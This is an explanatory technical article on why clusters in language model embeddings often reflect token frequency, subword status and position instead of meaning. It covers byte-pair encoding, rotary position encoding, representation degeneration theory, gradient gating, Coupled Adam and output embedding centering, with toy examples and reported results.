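# How token frequency, subword status and position shape clusters in language model embeddings

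## Embeddings, clusters and the surface variables that can explain them

A language model processes text as vectors, which are lists of usually hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each vector belongs to a token, a unit of text that can be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors, so a researcher who wants to know what a model has learned can run a clustering algorithm over the vectors and interpret each cluster as a concept, such as animals or vehicles. This interpretation is sometimes right, but a vector also depends on how often its token occurs in the training text, whether the token is a whole word or a fragment, and often where it appears in the text. Frequency, subword status and position are surface variables, which are properties of a token other than its meaning. A researcher who expects to find concepts can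 mistake a cluster that reflects one of these variables for a concept.

### From text to tokens

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues, 2024) points out that "tokenization" covers both building a fixed vocabulary of tokens and then splitting each incoming text into tokens from that vocabulary. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives 50,000 to 200,000 tokens as the typical vocabulary size and estimates that 30 to 40 percent of them are pieces of words.

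The usual way to build the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, a compression algorithm that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted for translation in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. It starts from single characters plus a mark for the end of a word. It counts every adjacent pair of symbols in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this for the number of merges the designer chooses. For example, with the words *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider*, the first four merges produce, in order, *r* with the end mark, *lo*, *low*, and *er* with the end mark. The word *lower*, which is not on the list, is then split into two tokens, *low* and *er*.

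Because the algorithm merges by count, subword status and frequency are loosely correlated. Common words become single tokens, while a rare word may reach the model in pieces. But an ending like *er* appears in a great many words and can be more frequent than most whole words. Merging also creates intermediate symbols that hardly ever appear on their own. Sennrich and colleagues mention *safeguar*, which was always merged into *safeguard* in their text. If a vocabulary keeps such symbols, they have vectors but almost no training text to learn them from.

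Token frequencies also span a very wide range. Under Zipf's law, the word of rank *r* in a frequency list occurs with frequency f(r) ∝ r^(−α), with α close to 1, so the thousandth word occurs about a thousandth as often as the first. In enwik8, a sample of Wikipedia, the ten most common words make up over 20 percent of all occurrences, according to *Frequency-Ordered Tokenization for Better Text Compression* (2026). Zipf's law describes words, but Berman and Stapleton (2026), in *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*, found that repeated byte-pair merges move token frequencies toward the same curve. The curve fits worst at its two ends, where the top few words occur more often than it predicts and the frequencies of the rarest words do not fall off smoothly. Because the range is so wide, researchers usually work with the logarithm of frequency.

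### One token's path through the model

A language model stores a table with one row per vocabulary entry. The row for the token *bank* is its input embedding, which is the same vector whether the text is about rivers or money. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the processing that follows as a stream, in which the input embedding passes through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks. Each block has two main components that take the current vector as input and add their output to it. Attention computes a weighted sum of information from other tokens in the context, and a feedforward network processes each token's vector separately. The vector at any layer is called a hidden state or contextual embedding. By the upper layers, the *bank* beside *river* and the *bank* beside *deposited* have quite different hidden states, although both started from the same input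 embedding.

After its last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final hidden state with a second set of vectors, the output embeddings, one for each token in the vocabulary. Each dot product is a score for that token coming next, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Some models use the same matrix for input and output embeddings, which is called weight tying. In these models, any change that training on token prediction makes to the output vectors also applies to the input vectors.

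Researchers can cluster either the embedding table or a collection of hidden states. The table contains every token once, while a collection of hidden states contains a token as often as it occurs in the sampled text, unless the researcher balances the sample. Zipf's law makes this difference large. With α exactly 1 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the rarer half of the vocabulary makes up about 6 percent of running text but half of the points in the table.

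### How position enters

Attention alone does not account for word order. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026), a survey of ways to add position information, shows that shuffling the input vectors shuffles the outputs in the same way and leaves them otherwise unchanged. Models that generate text left to right have one partial cue to order, since each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Two ways of adding position information matter most for interpreting clusters.

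GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT, models from 2018 to 2020, use learned absolute position embeddings. Each model has a second table with one vector per position, and that vector is added to the token embedding: h = e(token) + p(position). The input to the first block therefore already includes position, and a clustering algorithm cannot separate the two tables' contributions to a hidden state.

Most open models since about 2022 use rotary position embedding, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced. It adds nothing to the input. Inside attention, the model derives from each hidden state a query and a key, and the dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much the first draws on the second. Rotary encoding turns queries and keys, two coordinates at a time, by an angle proportional to their position. For a query *q* at position *m* and a key *k* at position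 *n*, the rotated product is

q · R((n − m)θ) k

where R is a rotation and θ sets its speed. Only the distance n − m remains in it. The rotation also leaves the length of each vector unchanged, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes, and models usually apply none to the values, the vectors that attention actually sums and passes on. Position can therefore reach the hidden states of such a model only indirectly, through which tokens attend to which. Li lists the Llama, Gemma and Qwen3 models among its users. Kimi K3, from 2026, has no explicit position encoding at all and relies on gating and decay in its recurrent layers. A finding about position in GPT-2 is thus a finding about an older design, and it needs a fresh test on current ones.

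### Measuring closeness

Five notions recur in this literature.

- The norm of a vector is its length, ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂² + …).
- Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length: cos(x, y) = x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖). It runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones.
- Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction accounts for a share of the total variance.
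- k-means divides vectors into *k* clusters so as to minimise the summed squared distance from each vector to the mean of its cluster. It assigns every vector to the nearest mean, recomputes the means and repeats until nothing changes.
- Anisotropy is an uneven spread of vectors over directions, so that even unrelated vectors have a high cosine similarity.

A cosine between two embeddings should be read against the average cosine between random words. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured this average in three models. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 through 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. If two random words have a cosine of 0.99, a pair with a cosine of 0.95 is unusually dissimilar, so Ethayarajh subtracted each layer's random average before interpreting the results. The high average is partly due to how training treats rare tokens.

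### A four-word example

Suppose a model had only two coordinates, the first for frequency and the second for meaning, with animals at 1 and vehicles at −1. Two words are common and two are rare (a whippet is a breed of dog, a landau a horse-drawn carriage):

dog (4, 1), car (4, −1), whippet (0, 1), landau (0, −1).

Suppose *dog*, *car*, *whippet* and *landau* have the embeddings (4, 1), (4, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), where the first coordinate separates common words from rare ones and the second separates animals from vehicles. Grouping the words by frequency gives cluster means of (4, 0) and (0, 0). Each word is at a squared distance of 1 from its mean, for a total error of 4. Grouping them into animals and vehicles gives means of (2, 1) and (2, −1), with each word at a squared distance of 4, for a total error of 16. K-means minimises this error, so with two clusters it separates common words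 from rare ones. *Dog* is also much closer to *car* than to *whippet* by cosine similarity. If the first coordinate is deleted, k-means separates animals from vehicles, and *dog* is closer to *whippet* than to *car*.

| | Both coordinates | Meaning coordinate only |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, split by frequency | 4 | 4 |
| Squared error, split by meaning | 16 | 0 |
| Cosine of *dog* and *car* | 0.88 | −1 |
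| Cosine of *dog* and *whippet* | 0.24 | 1 |

The second coordinate separates animals from vehicles perfectly in both columns, so the embeddings do encode the difference in meaning. The clusters follow frequency instead because the frequency gap, 4, is wider than the gap in meaning, 2. If the gaps were equal, the two splits would tie.

Scaling every vector to length 1 before clustering, a common precaution, does not group the animals together here. The best split then separates one rare word, either *whippet* or *landau*, from the other three words. The six pairwise cosines in this small space average −0.02, so it is not anisotropic by that measure. Frequency can therefore determine the clusters even when the vectors do not generally point in similar directions.

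Real embeddings have no labelled coordinates. Frequency and meaning each spread over many coordinates and correlate with each other, so deleting one is much harder than in the table.

### Decodable, dominant, explanatory

"The embeddings encode frequency" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them often gets cited for another.

The weakest claim is that the variable is *decodable*, meaning that someone can predict it from the vectors. The usual test is a linear probe, a simple linear model trained on the vectors. Ethayarajh states the premise that if such a model predicts a property accurately, the vectors must carry that information. *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* (2020) used linear regression to predict which of 512 positions each learned position vector stood for in three older models. The average error was about 1 position for GPT-2, 6 for RoBERTa and 34 for BERT.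 The paper concludes that the encoders, RoBERTa and especially BERT, did not learn absolute position. That seems too strong, because always guessing the middle position would give an average error of 128. Position is decodable from all three models, though with very different precision.

Being able to decode a variable from embeddings implies little about whether they cluster by it. If the frequency gap in the four-word example shrinks from 4 to 0.1, a probe can still separate common words from rare ones perfectly. But k-means now groups the words by meaning, because that grouping has an error of 0.01, compared with 4 for grouping by frequency.

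A variable is *dominant* when it accounts for much of the distance between vectors. In the original example, the first principal component is frequency, and it holds 80 percent of the variance. For real models, *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) plotted hidden states along their top two principal components. Frequent and rare words separated visibly in BERT and XLNet, but in GPT-2 and ELECTRA the points clumped too densely to support the same claim. This evidence comes from inspecting plots of models that are now several years old, but it does show that dominance varies between models. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) compared the dissimilarities among word embeddings with those that frequency rank alone would predict, and the correlation rose steadily throughout training. Frequency rank is therefore more than decodable,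 because it shapes the distances, but a rising correlation doesn't establish that it outweighs everything else.

The third claim is that a variable is *explanatory* for a particular cluster, meaning that the cluster's tokens are together because of it. A variable can dominate the whole set without explaining every cluster in it. In the example, frequency dominates the four words overall, but when only the common words are clustered, *dog* and *car* separate by meaning. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) clustered RoBERTa's input embeddings and found the same mixture at full scale. Fifty-nine clusters contained only special symbols and word parts, others collected words ending in *-ing* or *-ed*, and many followed meaning. No single conclusion about the embeddings would fit all of these clusters, and even for the 59, a shared property is only a candidate explanation, since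 some of the word-part clusters reflect further information about the parts. To show that a surface variable explains a cluster, one has to hold the variable fixed and check whether the grouping remains.

### Useful to the model, misleading to the reader

Surface variables help the model predict the next token. Common tokens are, by definition, more often the right answer, so it is useful for embeddings to encode frequency. If the four toy vectors are output embeddings and the context gives no hint of the topic, the last hidden state might be (1, 0). The scores are then 4 for *dog* and *car* and 0 for the other two, which softmax turns into about 49 percent for each common word and 1 percent for each rare one. This is a sensible guess, and it comes entirely from the frequency coordinate. If the context then suggests an animal and the hidden state becomes (1, 1), *dog* rises to 86 percent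 and *car* falls to 12. The model uses both coordinates, and the larger scale of the frequency coordinate doesn't hurt its predictions. Position and subword status also help, because a pronoun often refers to something nearby and the first piece of a split word is usually followed by its continuation.

Clustering, by contrast, combines all coordinates into one distance, in which the largest count most. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about anisotropy in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*. They suggest that concentration along a few directions may help a model generalise, but warn that people may "see" geometry that mostly reflects syntax and frequency. Training never optimised the geometry for studying meaning through clusters.

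## How training pushes rare tokens into the same region

Next-token prediction causes part of the frequency pattern in embeddings. At each position in the training text, training moves the output embedding of the correct token toward the current hidden state and moves those of the tens of thousands of other tokens away from it. Common tokens get many updates of both kinds, while rare tokens are almost always pushed away. Because all rare tokens are pushed away from the same hidden states, their embeddings drift in similar directions whatever the tokens mean. Researchers call this representation degeneration.

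### The gradient for one output embedding

Suppose the last hidden state is *h* and the next token in the text is *t*. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is −log p(t). If e(v) stands for the output embedding of token *v*, the softmax formula turns this into

loss = −h · e(t) + log Σ exp(h · e(j))

where the sum runs over every token *j* in the vocabulary. The gradient for e(v) is the direction in which a small change to e(v) raises the loss fastest, and gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way. The first term contributes −h if *v* is the target and nothing otherwise. The second contributes *h* times exp(h · e(v)) / Σ exp(h · e(j)), and that fraction is just p(v). Over many training examples the total is

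gradient for e(v) = Σ (p(v) − y(v)) h

where y(v) is 1 in the examples whose target is *v* and 0 in the rest.

For a token that never appears, y(v) is always 0, so the gradient is a sum of hidden states, each weighted by the probability the model wrongly gave the token. If two examples have hidden states (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), and the model gives an unseen token a probability of 0.1 in both, the gradient is 0.1 × (1, 0.2) + 0.1 × (1, −0.2) = (0.2, 0). The second coordinates cancel because they have opposite signs, leaving only the component the hidden states share, so training moves the embedding in the direction (−1, 0). Another unseen token, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.05, has the gradient (0.15, 0.01), which points almost the same way. Meaning affects these two gradients only through the probabilities, which barely change their direction.

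If the token is instead the target in the first example, its factor there is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 and the gradient becomes (−0.8, −0.2). Training then moves the embedding toward the hidden states, and by a much larger step. A common token gets enough of these steps to balance the pushes away from them. The two balance when the hidden states that precede the token add up to the same vector as all hidden states weighted by p(v). An unseen token has no such hidden states, so the push stops only when its probability reaches zero, which is impossible with a finite embedding.

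All of this concerns output embeddings. With weight tying, the input embeddings are the same vectors, so they move too. Without it, the input embedding of a token that never occurs gets no gradient, because the model never looks it up. It keeps its random starting value unless training includes weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights toward zero.

### Three theorems about unseen and rare tokens

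Gao, He and colleagues (2019) introduced the term representation degeneration in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*. They trained a Transformer with tied weights to translate English into German and projected its embeddings onto two dimensions. The points lay in a narrow cone, and almost every pair of words had a positive cosine. Two comparison sets were spread around the origin: word vectors from Word2Vec, an older method, and the output vectors of a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The digit network is a loose comparison because it has ten classes of similar frequency and no rare ones. In the translation data, even a common word like *is* makes up only about 1 percent of the text, so it is the wrong answer about 99 percent of the time.

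The first theorem covers a token that never appears, with everything else in the model held fixed. Gao and colleagues call a vector *u* a uniformly negative direction if u · h < 0 for every hidden state *h* in training. The unseen token's embedding *w* enters the loss only through terms of the form log(exp(h · w) + C), where *C* is the other tokens' total contribution. Each term is larger than log C and approaches it only as h · w goes to minus infinity. Moving *w* outward along *u* lowers every term, so if a uniformly negative direction exists, the best embedding is infinitely long. They also prove that the set of such directions is convex, meaning that any mixture of two of them is another.

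This alone does not put the unseen tokens close together. The vectors (−1, 0), (−1, 4) and (−1, −4) all have negative dot products with both hidden states above, so tokens could reach the same minimal loss while moving in very different directions. The gradient keeps them together because every update is a mixture of −(1, 0.2) and −(1, −0.2) and therefore points within about 11 degrees of (−1, 0).

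By the second theorem, a uniformly negative direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states, the set of all their weighted averages, does not contain the origin. The hull of the two example states is the line segment between them, which does not contain the origin. If the training text also produced a hidden state (−1, 0), the hull would be a triangle with the origin inside it, and no direction could be negative for all three states.

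Gao and colleagues argue that in real models the origin almost always lies outside the convex hull of the hidden states. Their argument uses layer normalization, which rescales each hidden state so that its coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1, then multiplies coordinate *k* by a learned scale g(k) and adds a learned shift b(k). Because the coordinates sum to zero before the scale and shift, the hull can contain the origin only if Σ b(k)/g(k) is exactly zero, and nothing in training enforces that.

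The argument is correct, but it does not show that the common push is large. The theorem holds whether the sum is 0.001 or 100, but at 0.001 the hidden states might point in nearly all directions and the common push might be tiny. The proof also requires the learned shift in normalisation, so it does not cover Llama and many other current models, which normalise without one.

The third theorem extends the result to tokens that do appear, but rarely. Let ε be the share of sentences that contain the token. The total loss is then (1 − ε)f + εg, where *f* is the loss on sentences without the token and *g* the loss on sentences with it. Suppose *f* curves upward everywhere by at least α, *g* never curves downward by more than β, and *g* stays between −G and G. If ε < α/(α + β), the best embedding for the total loss and the best embedding for *f* alone satisfy

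squared distance ≤ 4εG / (α − ε(α + β))

With α, β and G all set to 1, a token that appears in 1 percent of sentences ends up at most 0.20 from where it would be if it never appeared. For a token in 10 percent of sentences, the maximum distance is 0.71. Nearly all sentences that lack one rare token also lack any other given rare token, so the two tokens have nearly the same *f* loss and nearly the same best embedding.

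The requirement that *f* curve upward everywhere excludes the loss in the first theorem, which keeps falling all the way to infinity. Gao and colleagues have in mind training with a penalty on large weights, which adds the required curvature.

### Pushing the embeddings apart

If the trouble is that embeddings crowd together, an obvious remedy is to penalise crowding. Gao and colleagues added the average cosine between embeddings to the loss:

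total loss = prediction loss + (γ/N²) Σ cos(e(i), e(j))

Here *N* is the vocabulary size, the sum runs over all pairs of different tokens, and they set γ to 1. On WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, they measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. With the regulariser, perplexity fell from 65.8 to 64.1 for a fine-tuned recurrent model, and from 52.0 to 50.0 when the model also had a cache of recent words. In translation, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human reference translations, rose from 27.30 to 28.38 for English to German and from 31.00 to 31.93 for German to English. A larger English–German model gained less, from 28.40 to 28.94. The embeddings of the regularised model spread out around the origin.

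The penalty takes little compute because the sum over pairs simplifies. If ê(i) is the embedding scaled to length 1, the sum equals ‖Σ ê(i)‖² − N. The penalty reaches its minimum whenever the scaled vectors add up to zero, even if half of them belong to common tokens and sit at (1, 0) while the other half belong to rare tokens and sit at (−1, 0). In that case, frequency would determine every cosine.

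Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, proved that degeneration is still likely under certain conditions even with the cosine penalty. They proposed a different penalty, Laplacian regularization, and reported that it worked in language modelling experiments.

It is also unclear how much of the gain in perplexity and BLEU comes from the geometry. Gao and colleagues changed the geometry and the loss together, and extra penalties often help a model for other reasons. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 result by Ding and others in which restoring an even spread often brought no statistically significant gain.

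### Freezing the rare tokens

The theorems hold the rest of the model fixed, so they don't show how rare tokens affect common ones. Yu, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, tested this by intervening in training. They trained a six-layer Transformer on WikiText-103, which has about 103 million words, and classed the most common 30 percent of the vocabulary as frequent, the next 50 percent as medium and the last 20 percent as rare. In plots from early in training, the rare embeddings separated from the rest first, and the other groups followed.

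They then trained the model again with the rare embeddings frozen at their random starting values. They measured the spread of the embeddings with an isotropy score. For a direction *a*, let Z(a) = Σ exp(a · e(v)), where e(v) is the embedding of token v and the sum is over all tokens. The score is the smallest Z(a) divided by the largest, taken over the principal directions of the embedding matrix. An even spread gives a value near 1.

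| | Frequent | Medium | Rare | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, normal training | 16.58 | 224.24 | 813.76 | 20.77 |
| Perplexity, rare embeddings frozen | 16.48 | 233.92 | 3017.53 | 20.78 |
| Isotropy, normal training | 0.426 | 0.286 | 0.198 | 0.293 |
| Isotropy, rare embeddings frozen | 0.840 | 0.651 | 0.831 | 0.739 |

The rare group's isotropy of 0.831 means little because its frozen vectors are still random. The frequent embeddings were trained in both runs, and their isotropy was nearly twice as high when the rare embeddings were frozen. When Yu and colleagues unfroze the rare embeddings partway through training, the rare group's isotropy dropped steeply, and the frequent group's dropped afterward. Because the researchers chose when to unfreeze the rare embeddings, this timing is good evidence that rare tokens are a cause of the change in frequent ones. Without that intervention,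 the plots would have shown only that one drop came before the other.

Freezing ruins predictions for the rare tokens, so Yu and colleagues looked for the harmful part of the gradient. They divided the gradient into three parts: the pull toward contexts where the token is the right answer, the push away from contexts where the answer is a token outside the rare group, and the push away from contexts where the answer is another rare token. Blocking only the push from contexts with rare answers barely changed isotropy, leaving it at 0.317. Blocking the push from contexts with non-rare answers improved isotropy, and rare-token perplexity was almost ten times lower than with that push active. The push from contexts with non-rare answers is the same one as in the two-context example above.

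Adaptive gradient gating, which builds on this, weakens the push without removing it. It counts how often each rare token appeared over the last epoch (one pass through the data) and multiplies the push by the average number of appearances per step. A token that appeared in one step out of a hundred gets 1 percent of the normal push. A second, milder gate weakens the push that somewhat rare tokens exert on the rarest ones.

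In a model with the architecture of GPT-2 medium, gating cut the perplexity of rare tokens from 438.67 to 75.39 and raised overall isotropy from 0.377 to 0.813. Perplexity barely changed for frequent tokens, from 13.30 to 13.35, and stayed at 15.51 for the whole vocabulary. Without the main gate, isotropy fell to 0.367.

The geometry of ordinary words nevertheless improved a great deal. Yu and colleagues compared the cosines between word pairs with human ratings of their similarity. The rank correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.65 on RG65, a set of 65 noun pairs, and from 0.34 to 0.55 on the larger MEN set. It rose by only 0.04 on a set of rare words. In the plots, frequent and rare words occupied separate regions under normal training and overlapping regions with gating. Two models with the same overall perplexity can therefore differ sharply in how far frequency divides their embeddings and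 how well cosine similarity tracks meaning, so a detail of training can change a clustering result without changing perplexity.

### A shifted cloud instead of a cone

The narrow cone is misleading. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) credits this correction to Biś, Podkorytov and Liu, who found in 2021 that the embeddings are spread almost evenly in all directions around their mean, which lies away from the origin. A round cloud of points far from the origin fills only a narrow angle when viewed from there. For example, the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions once their mean, (10, 0), is subtracted.

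Subtracting the same vector from every embedding changes the cosines between them but not the distances. K-means uses distances, so a shift shared by all tokens cannot affect its clusters. K-means clusters that follow frequency must therefore come from differences between tokens, such as rare tokens having moved further than common ones.

The four toy words from earlier show that subtracting the mean can leave the frequency gap in place. The mean of *dog* (4, 1), *car* (4, −1), *whippet* (0, 1) and *landau* (0, −1) is (2, 0). Subtracting it gives (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The gap is still 4, and k-means still separates common words from rare ones. *Dog* also remains closer to *car*, with a cosine of 0.6, than to *whippet*, at −0.6. Real embeddings that are almost even around their mean should have less of this problem than the toy ones. But embeddings with hundreds of dimensions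 can be almost even overall and still have one or two directions that encode frequency, which is a reason for caution when using centering for analysis.

### Why the mean moves

Biś and colleagues explained the shift by what they called the common enemy effect: each hidden state pushes away every token except the target, so nearly the whole vocabulary moves together. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk point out that this is incomplete. For one training example, the gradients of all output embeddings add up to

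Σ (p(v) − y(v)) h = (1 − 1) h = 0

because the probabilities sum to 1 and exactly one token is the target. The many small pushes away equal the one large pull in total. Under plain gradient descent, with or without momentum, the mean embedding therefore stays exactly where it started. Individual tokens still move, and rare ones still drift away from the hidden states, but other tokens move the opposite way to compensate.

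Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. It keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient, called the second moment, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Parameters whose gradients are usually small therefore get larger steps relative to their gradients. The size of an embedding's gradients depends on how often its token appears, so Adam scales updates differently for rare and common tokens, which upsets the balance between them.

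Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk derived the dependence on frequency partly from theory and partly from measurement. When a token is the target, its squared gradient contains the factor (1 − p)², whose average did not vary with token frequency. When it is not the target, the factor is p², whose average grew in proportion to frequency. Since a token is the target roughly in proportion to its frequency, both parts of the average squared gradient are proportional to frequency. Direct measurements of the second moment agreed, with a straight-line fit against frequency accounting for 85 percent of the variation on average.

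In a three-token example, the target token has probability 0.8, the other two have 0.1 each, and the target occurs 100 times as often as either of them. Plain gradient descent moves their embeddings by 0.2h, −0.1h and −0.1h, up to a common factor, where h is the hidden state. These steps sum to zero. If the common token's second moment is 100 times as large, Adam divides its step by a number 10 times as large. If the rare tokens still move by −0.1h each, the common one moves by only 0.02h. The steps then sum to −0.18h, so the mean embedding moves away from the hidden state.

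The remedy, Coupled Adam, replaces each token's second moment with the average over the vocabulary, so all embeddings have the same step size. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk compared it with standard Adam in GPT-2-style models of 125 to 760 million parameters, with three runs per setting, and in more modern models of 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters, with one run each. All the models used weight tying. In the table, relative shift is the length of the mean embedding divided by the average length of an embedding, and word similarity is the correlation between the embeddings' cosine similarities and human similarity ratings over four sets of word pairs.

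| Model and training tokens | Optimizer for embeddings | Relative shift | Isotropy | Word similarity | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million, 20 billion tokens | Adam | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3.03 |
| | Coupled Adam | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 2.97 |
| | Gradient descent with momentum | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 3.00 |
| 2.6 billion, 52 billion tokens | Adam | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 2.257 |
| | Coupled Adam | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 2.273 |
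| 2.6 billion, 210 billion tokens | Adam | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 2.131 |
| | Coupled Adam | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 2.129 |

The gradient descent run is the cleanest test of the theory because it changes only how the embeddings are updated and keeps the model, data and loss the same. The shift almost disappears, as the zero sum predicts. If all embeddings had the same length, the average cosine would be the square of the relative shift, or roughly 0.67 for the small model under Adam and practically zero under the other two optimizers. The isotropy column adds less information than it seems to, because the score depends strongly on the mean. The isotropy scores of Yu and colleagues also depend strongly on the mean, so some of what they measured was probably a shift of the whole cloud.

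The word similarity column is more informative for anyone who wants to read meaning from embeddings. In the smallest model, which has 125 million parameters, cosines under standard Adam had almost no correlation with human judgments, and the correlation fell with more training, from 0.15 after 5 billion tokens to 0.09 after 10 billion and 0.05 after 20 billion. The larger models reached about 0.54 with the same optimizer, and Coupled Adam raised this only to about 0.67. Because the larger models also differ from the small ones in architecture, data and batch size, we can't tell which difference helped. The result from the smallest model can't be assumed to hold for current models, which are larger still.

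Coupled Adam has little effect on prediction. It was slightly worse than standard Adam for the larger models at the shorter training lengths, and its advantage of 0.002 at 210 billion tokens comes from a single run. It also leaves frequency information in the embedding table, since the length of an embedding still tracked token frequency. In the smallest model, the correlation was 0.77, compared with −0.66 under standard Adam.

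Some shift also remained in the large models. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect, but did not test, that weight tying causes it, because the gradients from the shared matrix's use as input embeddings need not sum to zero.

### Holding the mean at zero

The drift can continue for so long because it doesn't change the prediction loss, so the loss doesn't pull the mean back. If μ is the mean output embedding and h is the hidden state, the mean score over the vocabulary is μ · h, as Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) note in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*. Subtracting μ from every embedding lowers every score by μ · h, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. In the toy example with hidden state (1, 0), the scores 4, 4, 0 and 0 become 2, 2, −2 and −2, and each common word still gets a probability of about 49 percent.

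The shift can make the scores very large, and computers round large numbers coarsely. Stollenwerk and colleagues repeat an example with one score of 128.5 and ten scores of 128. The first token should get a probability of 0.142, but if the computer rounds 128.5 down to 128, the probability becomes 0.091. Errors like this can make training diverge. To prevent them, Stollenwerk and colleagues either subtract the mean μ after every training step or add a small penalty, 0.0001 × ‖μ‖², to the loss.

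They trained models of 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates, from 0.0003 to 0.3, with and without weight tying. They compared remedies by learning rate sensitivity, the average gap between the loss at each rate and the loss at the best rate. For the largest model without tying, sensitivity was 0.412 with no remedy, 0.253 with weight decay and 0.109 with z-loss, a common penalty on large scores. It fell to 0.061 with the mean subtracted and 0.056 with the penalty on the mean. Soft-capping, which squeezes scores into a fixed range, did about as well, at 0.073. The ranking was similar with tying.

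These experiments support the account of the drift. Models without tying still developed large mean shifts at high learning rates, so the output side alone can produce one. Subtracting the mean did no harm, as expected if the shift does not affect prediction. However, the models were small, and the instability appeared at learning rates far above the usual ones.

### Whether anisotropy is inherent to Transformers

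The accounts so far attribute the effect to token frequencies, the softmax loss and the optimizer, and none involves attention. According to Kulkarni and colleagues, Godey and others (2024) argue instead that anisotropy is inherent to the Transformer architecture, not just a by-product of the data. Separate theoretical work attributes the collapse of hidden states in the middle layers to self-attention.

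Machina and Mercer took the opposite position in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers* (2024). According to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, they found that the large Pythia models are more isotropic than similar models and attributed this to the absence of weight tying. Transformers without strong anisotropy refute the claim that the architecture always produces it, but they don't establish weight tying as the cause, because model families differ in many ways at once. The mean shifts in untied models at high learning rates are also evidence against the idea that untying fully removes anisotropy from output embeddings.

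Varying the training while keeping the architecture fixed separates the causes better. Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 models of 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and measured the effective rank of the output embeddings, which is roughly the share of available directions that the vectors use. Larger batches and stronger weight decay both raised it. Among models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same loss, it ranged from about 40 to 80 percent. They think small batches lower the rank because frequent tokens dominate the gradients, while rare tokens contribute only scattered and inconsistent ones. That fits the frequency account, but they did not vary token frequencies to test it.

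One of their comparisons does point to architecture. Pythia-14M's effective rank fell sharply late in training. This did not happen in a model with the same configuration except that its attention and feedforward components ran sequentially instead of in parallel. Architecture may therefore play a role, but a single pair of small models can't show how large it is.

Studies may disagree partly because they measure different vectors. In the 108 models, the final hidden states had low cosine similarity and varied little across training setups, even where the output embeddings had crowded together. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that hidden states and output embeddings should not be analysed interchangeably. The low similarity contrasts with GPT-2, where Ethayarajh found cosines close to 1 in the last layer. Attention could well shape the hidden states while the softmax and Adam shape the embedding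 table, in which case evidence about one would not support conclusions about the other.

Embeddings in released models are still usually spread unevenly. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) plotted the cosines between input embeddings for a range of models, and in almost all of them the values were not centred on zero. The drift of the output embeddings is enough to explain this in models that use the same weights for input and output embeddings. It is not enough on its own in other models, because their input embeddings get no gradient directly from the softmax layer. The mean of those embeddings must have been away from zero from the start or been shifted by gradients that passed through the rest of the network.

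## Frequency in the token embedding table

Researchers found frequency effects in word vectors before large language models existed. Word2Vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) learn one fixed vector for each word from the words around it, so their vectors resemble an input embedding table. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) examined six sets of such vectors. In every set, the mean vector was well away from zero, with a length between about a sixth and a half of the average length of the word vectors. After they subtracted the mean, roughly 10 of the 300 directions still held a disproportionate share of the variance. In their plots, a word's position along the top two directions varied with its frequency.

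*FRAGE* (Gong, He and colleagues, 2018) classed the most frequent 20 percent of words as popular and the rest as rare, then found the nearest neighbours of sampled words by cosine in Word2Vec and in a translation Transformer. Popular words had sensible neighbours, but those of *Peking* in Word2Vec included *quickest*, *multicellular* and *epigenetic*, while *Beijing* and *China* were far away. More than 90 percent of rare words' neighbours were also rare, compared with the roughly 80 percent expected by chance, since 80 percent of the vocabulary counted as rare. The odd neighbours show that the embeddings of rare words captured little meaning, but not that they encoded frequency. A plot of the top two directions is better evidence for frequency, because rare and popular words occupied different regions.

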